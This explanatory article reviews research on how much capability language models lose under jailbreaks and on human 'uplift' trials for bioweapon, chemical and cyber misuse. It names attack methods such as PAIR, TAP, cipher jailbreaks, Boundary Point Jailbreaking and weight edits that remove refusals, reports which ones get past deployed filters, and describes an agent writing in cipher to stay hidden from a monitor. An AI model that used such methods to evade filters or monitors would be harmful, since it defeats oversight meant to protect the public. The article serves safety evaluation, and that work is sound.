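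They then tried eight attacks. Two were baselines that directly undid the refusal, one by adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt and the other by further training. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for text that makes compliance more likely. MultiJail translates the request. PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request until the target model answers.

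The tax is

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

The baseline for the jailbreak tax is the original model's accuracy, before anyone made it refuse. Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered under attack, so a refusal lowers the success rate but doesn't increase the tax.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. Suppose an attack gets it to answer 400 of 1,000 problems, and 300 of those answers are right. The success rate is 40% and the jailbroken accuracy is 300/400, or 75%. The tax is (93.9 − 75)/93.9, or about 20%. The attacker ends up with correct answers to 30% of the problems, which is also what the three quantities give when multiplied:

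share of requests answered correctly = success rate × baseline accuracy × (1 − tax)

Here that is 0.40 × 0.939 × 0.80 = 0.30.

The formula's two accuracies can come from different questions. If an attack succeeds mainly on easy problems, the jailbroken accuracy will be too high and the tax too low. Computing both accuracies on only the questions that the attacked model answered would remove this bias.

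### From no loss to 92%

The largest loss of accuracy in the study was 92%. On Llama 3.1 70B with the system prompt, PAIR reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. The contrary instruction did not reduce accuracy in maths or biology, and many-shot jailbreaking and further training reduced it only a little. The models still had their ability once these three attacks had removed the refusals, so teaching them to refuse had not damaged it.

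Wrong answers could look plausible. In one published example, a model correctly calculated that one cargo worker earned 20 kilograms more than another. When the same problem was about drug smuggling and the prompt included a jailbreak, the model gave a detailed explanation but incorrectly answered 7.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack succeeds and its jailbreak tax, the share of its accuracy the model loses. GCG and TAP had similar success rates on the maths problems but very different taxes. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions but hardly reduced accuracy. On Llama 3.1 405B, the attacks that succeeded most often on biology tended to have the highest taxes. Ranking attacks by success rate can therefore put them in the wrong order for an attacker who needs correct answers. Given Llama 70B's baseline accuracy on GSM8K,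 an attack with a 90% success rate and a 91% tax would yield correct answers to about 8% of the problems, while one with a 20% success rate and no tax would yield 19%.

Harder problems did not consistently raise the tax. PAIR reduced the 70B model's accuracy by more than 80% on the hardest competition problems, but by slightly more than that on school maths. Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy either, and the tax stayed high for most attacks across the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost at most 26% of its accuracy on the reworded maths problems, even though PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of them. The model, the problems and the source of the refusals all differed from those in the Llama tests, so it is unclear which of them explains the smaller loss.

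A smaller test, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026), had a similar result. The paper describes new filters for Anthropic's models and also measures how attacks on the older filters affected the model's accuracy. Without a jailbreak, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another, which are relative losses, or jailbreak taxes, of 34% and 56%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the second attack left the model not far above that. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

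### Stronger models lose less

In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the jailbreak tax, the capability a model loses when jailbroken, had become small on the company's best models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked deployed safeguards, either through Anthropic's bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) or at the British and American government AI safety institutes. Nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher.

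The five models ranged from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The researchers also ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting, where it writes out much more reasoning before it answers. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy under the jailbreaks, for three of the five question sets. The last column shows the average relative loss in accuracy across all five sets.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP biology | CloningScenarios | Mean loss, all five sets |
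|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 85.5% → 73.8% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 7.7% |

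Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, under an average jailbreak, beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five question sets. On these questions, an attacker would do better with the jailbroken newer model than with a compliant older one.

Most of the remaining 7.7% loss comes from one question set, CloningScenarios, which has long problems about laboratory cloning. The loss was 24.5% on that set and averaged about 3.5% on the other four. The 24.5% is a rough figure, because the accuracies on CloningScenarios are consistent with a set of only 33 questions, where each question is worth three percentage points.

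The same set shows that a higher tax doesn't always mean less help for an attacker. When Opus 4.6 used maximum thinking, its accuracy on CloningScenarios under the jailbreaks, which is what matters to an attacker, rose from 62.7% to 73.2%. Its tax still rose from 17.3% to 24.5%, because its baseline accuracy improved even more.

Much of the trend across models seems to come from the ciphers, which weaker models often can't decode. When Zhu and colleagues went through the GPQA transcripts of three models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. For jailbreaks without ciphers, the capability loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed in single digits. Across all 28 jailbreaks, those that added more text to the prompt tended to reduce capability more (a rank correlation of 0.69).

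In the earlier study, by contrast, bigger Llama models did no better than small ones. One possible explanation for the difference is that the improvement begins at a level of ability the Llama models hadn't reached. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the newer study, scores 82.2% on the WMDP biology questions, almost the same as the 82.8% of Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest Llama in the older one, though the two teams may have used slightly different questions and prompts.

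The studies also used different attacks. Zhu and colleagues used only jailbreaks that apply a fixed template or code, so the original question can be recovered. PAIR and TAP, which had some of the highest jailbreak taxes in 2025, have a language model rewrite the prompt, which can bury or distort information that even a very capable model can't recover. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, but it may not always have complied. Running PAIR and TAP on the newer Claude models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the attacks.

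### Recall, reasoning and long tasks

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy less on questions that mainly test memory than on questions that require reasoning. To measure how much reasoning each question set requires, Zhu and colleagues compared a model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its best accuracy when prompted to reason first. The difference was about 1 point for WMDP biology and 25 points for GPQA Diamond. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP biology and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

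The three most capable models generally lost more accuracy on the sets that needed more reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 across the five sets). Haiku 4.5 lost roughly a third of its accuracy on every set, as one would expect if it often failed to read the question. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because five sets are very few for a correlation and they differ in subject and length.

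If small errors accumulate across steps, a jailbreak should reduce capability even more on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time normally and 97% of the time under a jailbreak, a relative loss of about 2% per step. If a 20-step task requires every step to be right and errors are independent, the chance of finishing correctly falls from 0.99^20, or 82%, to 0.97^20, or 54%, a relative loss of about a third.

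A preliminary experiment fits that expectation. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The model worked as an agent, searching the web and delegating parts of the work to copies of itself. Its average score was 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks lowered that score by an average of 40.0%, to about 35%, with individual reductions ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%.

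The 40% figure has less to do with compounding errors than it might seem. When Zhu and colleagues applied the cipher jailbreaks unmodified, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor would have caught. They therefore told it to write in cipher throughout, but it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. They cite earlier work in which models could translate a cipher accurately but reasoned badly in it. So part of the loss comes from hiding from a monitor, and an attacker whom nobody is monitoring, such as one running downloaded weights, would avoid that part. A more skilled attacker might also lose less capability, while one who had to stay in cipher the whole time might lose more. AgentHarm, an earlier test of harmful multi-step tasks, found little loss among jailbroken agents but tried only one jailbreak.

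### The attack that costs almost nothing

The average capability loss across 28 jailbreaks doesn't describe what any particular attacker would face. Most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so their effect on capability matters little to someone attacking Anthropic's models. The relevant measure is how much capability a model loses under the attacks that do get through.

Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts and counted how often Anthropic's filter let the exchange pass. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that they call the strongest known against deployed safeguards, passed 92% to 100% of the time on the three models with the filter and reduced their accuracy by less than 5%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the reduction was about 2%. The closest alternative passed 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced accuracy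 by 10% to 14%. Some elaborate ciphers passed 52% to 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third.

With 25 prompts, these pass rates are imprecise (23 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to 98%), and a reply that gets past a filter isn't necessarily useful. The finding that little capability is lost is better supported, because it comes from all five question sets. Zhu and colleagues also compared 135 versions of the Boundary Point attack and found no relation between how well a version got past the filter and how much it reduced the model's capability (a correlation of −0.07).

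When a model's weights are public, attackers can alter them instead of the prompt. This is not a jailbreak as the term is used here, but it produces the same mismatch between compliance and ability. In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in three ways: rewarding harmful replies, training the model to imitate them, and editing out the internal feature most associated with refusing. A GPT-4o mini judge gave all the altered models close to the top mark for harmfulness.

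On GSM8K, however, Llama's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 81.5% with rewards, 84.2% with editing and 0.7% with imitation. These are jailbreak taxes of 4%, 0.5% and 99%. Qwen's were about 3%, 3% and 87%. The judge still rated a model as maximally dangerous when it could no longer do school arithmetic. That model may still have given competent answers on the harmful subjects it was trained to imitate, which a maths test can't measure. In the study by Nikolić and colleagues, further training reduced capability very little, probably because they trained on correct answers to ordinary questions. The jailbreak tax therefore varies even between types of fine-tuning.

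### What exam questions can't measure

All of these estimates of lost capability depend on the assumption that a jailbreak degrades answers to dangerous requests as much as answers to exam questions. There are reasons to expect both overestimates and underestimates.

Multiple-choice tests understate the loss. Guessing on WMDP scores about 25%, so Llama 3.1 70B, with a baseline of 79.2%, could hardly lose more than 68% of its accuracy there even if a jailbreak wiped out everything it knew. On GSM8K, where it must produce the number itself, the loss can approach 100%. Subtracting 25 points from accuracy both with and without the jailbreak raises Haiku 4.5's loss on WMDP biology from 33% to 47%, and that of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking from 2.3% to 3.2%. The loss still declines with capability after this correction.

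Zhu and colleagues also often gave the answer options in plain text, after the model had reasoned about the disguised question. A model that had decoded only half of the question might work out the rest from the options. Someone who wants a laboratory procedure has no answer options to give the model, and may need the whole answer disguised to get it past a filter. For both reasons, the test probably underestimates how much capability the model loses.

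For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten prompt styles, such as requesting an explanation first or asking the model to criticise its own answer, and kept the best score. No single style scored best more than about 20% of the time. This method imitates an attacker who tunes the attack, but the researchers chose the best style after scoring the answers, and a real attacker has no correct answer to the dangerous question to score against. Such an attacker could tune on harmless questions instead, as the researchers did, though the best style might not work as well on dangerous ones. The baseline was also the best of ten, which should cancel some of the luck.

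Tests on harmless questions also can't show whether a model deliberately gives false answers to harmful ones. A model could answer ordinary biology questions with only a 2% drop in accuracy and still falsify its answers about weapons under the same jailbreak. The reworded maths problems come closer to testing this, but a wrong answer to one of them could be accidental or deliberate.

Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy over every question in a set, so a refusal to answer a suspicious-looking prompt counted as lost ability. The formula of Nikolić and colleagues would have counted it as a failed attack. Some of the loss that Zhu and colleagues measured may therefore reflect refusals rather than reduced ability. They expect the trend to hold for other companies' models, but they tested models from only one developer.

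### Why a fixed discount fails

Applying the 33.1% tax measured on Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking predicts a jailbroken accuracy of about 62% on GPQA Diamond, but the observed average was 87.3%. Applying the 7.7% tax from Opus 4.6 to the agent tasks gives too high a score, about 54% when the observed score was about 35%. The tax depends on the model, the attack and the task together, so Zhu and colleagues advise against counting on it in a safety case without testing that combination.

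Average success rates and average jailbreak taxes can't simply be combined. Suppose one attack succeeds 95% of the time and reduces the model's performance by 2%, while another never succeeds but would reduce performance by 60% if it did. The average success rate is 47.5% and the average tax is 31%, so multiplying 47.5% by the remaining 69% implies that attackers keep about a third of the model's normal performance. But anyone who uses the first attack keeps 93% of it.

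Reports of success rates for newer models often omit the information needed for this calculation. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues did not measure how the jailbreaks affected accuracy. They built their scoring rubrics from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the rubrics could have given other models credit for repeating its recurring mistakes. They noticed that chaining several disguises tends to produce prompts that models can't parse, and allowed only one per attack, which would have excluded some of the combinations that reduce capability most.

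Other testers include a comparison with normal performance in their definition of success. Cunningham and colleagues counted a reply about weapons as harmful only if it covered at least half as many rubric points as the reply of a model without safeguards. This limits how much detail a harmful reply can omit, although it could still cover the points incorrectly. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, like the Frontier Model Forum's proposal, grades the capability an attacker gains. It lowers the grade if only some of the outputs work and an expert has to identify which ones.

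The Claude results suggest that the jailbreak of Kimi K3.1 Pro lowers the model's performance only slightly, since the model is capable and the attack adds only a few lines of text. This conclusion extrapolates to another company's model, and it may not hold for long hacking tasks. FAR.AI could easily test it by adding the same text before harmless science questions and coding tasks and comparing the scores with the model's usual ones.

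## What access to a model adds to a person's ability

The jailbreak tax compares a model's performance under attack with its normal performance. A model that keeps 98% of that performance may still add little to what the attacker could have done with a search engine, and one that loses a third may still be the best help available. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than the same person could with other available resources. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who have access to the model with people who don't.

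### Why uplift takes two groups

Let Y₁ be 1 if a person would complete a task with the model and 0 if not, and let Y₀ be the same for that person without the model. The person's uplift is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both values, because someone who has finished a task with help can't go back to not knowing how. Researchers therefore recruit many people and let chance decide who gets the model. The two groups should then be alike on average in skill, patience and everything else that affects the result, so the difference in their completion rates estimates the average uplift:

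uplift = Pr(completion with model and internet) − Pr(completion with internet only)

Without random assignment, the people who chose to use a model might have been more motivated or more able. Uplift is the completion rate with the model minus the rate without it. Many studies instead report a risk ratio, which divides the first rate by the second. A rise from 1% to 3% is an uplift of 2 percentage points and a risk ratio of 3, while a rise from 40% to 60% is an uplift of 20 points and a risk ratio of 1.5. Readers need both completion rates to tell these cases apart.

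Such a trial measures the effect of access to a model, while a jailbreak success rate measures how often safeguards fail to block that access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Someone who got past every safeguard on Fable should gain about as much as someone using Mythos, even though the two products could have very different jailbreak success rates.

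Researchers must also decide whether participants get the model with its safeguards on. A trial with the safeguards off estimates how much people would gain if the safeguards failed completely, which a jailbreak success rate does not measure. If the safeguards are on, a null result could mean either that the model couldn't help or that it refused to. Combining that result with a jailbreak success rate would also count the safeguards twice.

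### 153 novices in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions trying to learn the techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that check a conversation for dangerous content. Staff gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the materials were harmless substitutes.

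The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

With only nine completions, this null result rules out little. The interval is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. Two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to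 have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate to 13.2%.

Hong and colleagues combined the trial's five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is reasonable for a typical task but too strong for the whole workflow.

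The model group also got further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. The estimated probability that access helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Someone with more time than the trial's eight weeks might turn that faster progress into a finished product, but the trial can't show whether they would.

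These results make a high jailbreak success rate weaker evidence of danger for the models of mid-2025. Novices rarely finished even without classifiers, so an attack that removed the classifiers would have helped a similar novice modestly at most on a typical task. By the same reasoning, blocking jailbreaks on those models prevented less harm than a low success rate might suggest. Neither conclusion applies to more capable models or users.

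### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the null result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey badly. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Between weeks two and eight, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

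Many participants also seem to have failed because they lacked a workable plan. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which they could do at a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had asked for several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

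The laboratory success rate was therefore as high as 41% (12/29), rather than the 21% (12/56) that the original count implied. If a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% had again succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is probably too optimistic, since people who picked the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so lack of laboratory skill was also an obstacle.

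SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that that obstacle is not reassuring, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive, which experts had expected to be difficult. But the later tasks were harder than expected, so how much protection inexperience provides depends on which skills an attack needs.

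According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better. A jailbreak success rate that counts only compliance would not measure this improvement.

### Large gains at a computer

On tasks done entirely at a computer, models helped novices much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and problems from eight sets related to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with models and with only the internet. Another 47, with scientific and programming backgrounds, typically did one task under one condition.

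Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. However, they label the interval as one for an odds ratio, which overstates the ratio of accuracies. In their adjusted estimate, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large gain. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without. Experts working without models scored 0.222, with 15 to 30 minutes per question.

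Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253. The novices therefore ignored or misused some of the models' help, and a test of the model alone would overstate what they could achieve with it. The novices' uplift could also grow without any change in the models, as people learn to use them better.

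Participants with access to a model did better on every task set except a long virology exercise, where the group without models scored slightly higher (0.582 compared with 0.534). Zhang and colleagues gave every participant in that exercise the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the need for a model's help in finding the right source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

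The same model can show a large benefit in a study of planning done at a computer and no detectable benefit in a laboratory study of finished projects. Suppose a project needs both a correct plan and competent laboratory work, and that the two are independent. A model doubles the chance of a correct plan from 20% to 40% but leaves the chance of competent laboratory work at 10%, so the chance of finishing rises from 2% to 4%. The risk ratio is 2 for both the plan and the whole project. But in a trial with 75 people in each group, the expected number of completions is 1.5 without the model and 3 with it, a difference too small for a statistical test to distinguish from chance.

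Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study used models with their safeguards on, and 89.6% of them reportedly had little difficulty getting the information they wanted. That figure counts participants whose written responses gave no indication of trouble with safeguards, which is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards failed, but many of the questions resemble those in a biology exam, and developers may not have meant to stop their models from answering them.

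If novices can gain this much by asking technical questions that models rarely refuse, they may not need a jailbreak. A low jailbreak success rate on openly harmful requests would then measure refusal accurately but miss an important route to uplift.

### Earlier and smaller studies

The first controlled studies found no clear effect, but they tested much weaker models than today's. In 2024, RAND reported on 15 teams that it had randomly assigned to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plans did not differ significantly in viability between the two groups (p = 0.64) and that the models dated from the summer of 2023. Those models also refused some requests, so the study tested safeguards and capability together.

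OpenAI ran a similar study with GPT-4 in the same year, using 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to a version of the model without the usual refusals raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. Such trials remained rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with reporting one. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

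A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested hands-on work rather than planning. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If access made no difference, chance would still give the model group a lead at least this large about 26% of the time. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups.

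Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should focus on how a model helps or hinders people, because the groups will usually be too small for firm statistics. For example, they observed an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly telling volunteers to press red buttons on equipment that had none. A jailbreak judge would probably rate that advice as specific and convincing.

### Expert-level instructions without uplift

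Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger study of planning. They had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet, and another used a pre-release model from the start. A third group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Experts graded all the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

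An uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. But the experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological cases, 26% of nuclear cases and 19% of biological cases.

These results are the most direct evidence that a model can give good answers without providing uplift. A jailbreak judge that looked for expert-level instructions would have rated the chemical and radiological answers as about equally dangerous, but access made people's plans materially better only in the radiological domain. In the chemical domain, the internet may already have supplied much of what people needed, or they may have failed to use the good advice.

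The standard is demanding, so the other three domains may have had real uplift that fell short of it. The comparison of revised plans may instead overstate uplift, because no group revised its plans without the model. Some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time to work.

Amazon then trained the model further on the problem areas and updated its content filters, and a retest found no material uplift in any domain. These safeguards reduced what participants could get from the model, but it may still have the knowledge, so someone with a working jailbreak might still get the original benefit. A high jailbreak success rate on radiological requests would therefore be more worrying for this model than the same rate on biological ones.

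### Novices or experts?

Most trials recruit novices, because there are many of them and they have the most to learn. They are also the people currently held back by a lack of knowledge. If a model could replace years of training, far more people would be capable of an attack.

Critics argue that novices can't make good use of what a model offers. Hong and colleagues note that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices for this reason, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use models to fill gaps in their knowledge. OpenAI's 2024 figures weakly support this. In Hong and colleagues' trial, previous biology experience made no clear difference to how much the models helped with cell culture, but none of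 the participants had much experience.

Whether a model helps novices or experts more depends partly on how one measures uplift. Suppose access raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% and an expert's from 20% to 30%. The novice has the larger risk ratio (3 compared with 1.5), but the expert gains 10 percentage points and the novice only 0.2. Access would therefore add more successful attacks by novices than by experts only if more than 50 novices made an attempt for every expert who did. Novices could well outnumber experts by that much among people who hold a grudge and have internet access, but this is less clear among people willing to spend months on a project.

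Gains among experts are hard to measure because experts may already be able to do most of the task, and they are expensive and hard to recruit in large numbers. Hong's and Romero-Severson's laboratory trials both used novices, so the evidence for larger gains among experts still comes mainly from written plans. Jailbreak tests rarely specify whether the person asking is a novice or an expert, so we can't tell from the success rate alone which group's gain is relevant.

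### Thresholds at the frontier

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic defines two capability thresholds, each for a different kind of user. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

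Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, though it says this is hard to be sure of. It judges that none has crossed CB-2, but it called its June 2026 decision on Claude Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also places that model above CB-1 and below CB-2, because it shares several of the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1.

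Some of the evidence comes from small trials, such as one Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

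A protocol with four fatal errors fails, as does one with seven, so whether this counts as uplift depends on whether the user can fix the remaining errors. The groups were also very small. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal errors, fewer than the 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because the earlier group had an extra day or perhaps by chance.

The September tests of Mythos 5.1 gave mixed evidence on the dispute about experts. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. But in an exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease, graders couldn't reliably tell the work of teams with plant disease specialists from that of teams with general microbiologists. The strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The exercise had only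 five teams, and each also included an expert in using language models.

By November the gains were mostly in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time comparisons rely on opinions about what would have happened without the model, which a trial with a control group would have measured. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hasn't crossed the CB-2 threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what result would count as crossing it, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

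Full trials are too slow to keep up with model releases. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR argues that the cost is comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks and that later trials could be quicker. In the meantime, developers rely heavily on tests of the model alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three such tests that OpenAI reported. In one of OpenAI's own, the model estimates how likely unpublished experiments are to support a hypothesis. In another, from Sequitur Research, it carries out simulated laboratory work. These tests measure the model's capability, but Zhang and colleagues' results show how far a novice assisted by a model can fall short of it.

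Once a developer assumes that a model provides dangerous uplift, its case for releasing the model depends largely on safeguards, so the jailbreak success rate matters much more. This is why FAR.AI's failure to find a universal attack against Claude Fable 5 is valuable, while the same result would hardly matter for a model that provided no dangerous uplift.

### Uplift in hacking

Trials provide less evidence about cyberattacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed novices who used AI agents as they took up capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into practice systems. It found that the agents made it easier to get started by giving novices a structure to follow. The study looked at how people learn and had no randomised control group, so it can't show how much more the novices achieved than they would have without AI.

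Trials with people may also matter less for hacking. An agent can carry out much of a hacking task itself, and its user can check at once whether the result works. When the person supplies little more than the goal, the model's own ability is a reasonable estimate of what a novice can do with it, which is not true of laboratory work. Developers can therefore more safely base their cyber thresholds on tests of the model alone. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* that OpenAI says its Astra model has crossed the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. For such a model, jailbreak success on hacking requests is much closer to a direct measure of what an attacker gains than jailbreak success on questions about pathogens.

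### Compared with what?

Every uplift figure depends on what the comparison group can use. In most of these trials, that group had the internet but no AI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview tests measure uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. But an attacker today can also use any other available model, including open-weight ones whose safeguards nobody can enforce.

Suppose a person has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task with the internet alone, 12% with the best existing open-weight model, and 15% with a newly released one. The new model's uplift is 10 percentage points over the internet alone, which is what AI as a whole has added to the danger, and 3 points over the best existing open-weight model, which is what this release adds. A developer who used only the 3-point figure could justify a long series of releases, each adding 3 points, without noticing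 the total increase.

The same choice affects how to read the test of Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker who has that jailbreak faces almost no barrier to using the model's capabilities. The release added little if older open-weight models already gave the same help, but it may have added a lot if that help previously came only from closely guarded models, and nobody can recall the weights. FAR.AI's test had no comparison group, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. A cheap first step would be to give the same requests to the best earlier open-weight model and have experts compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

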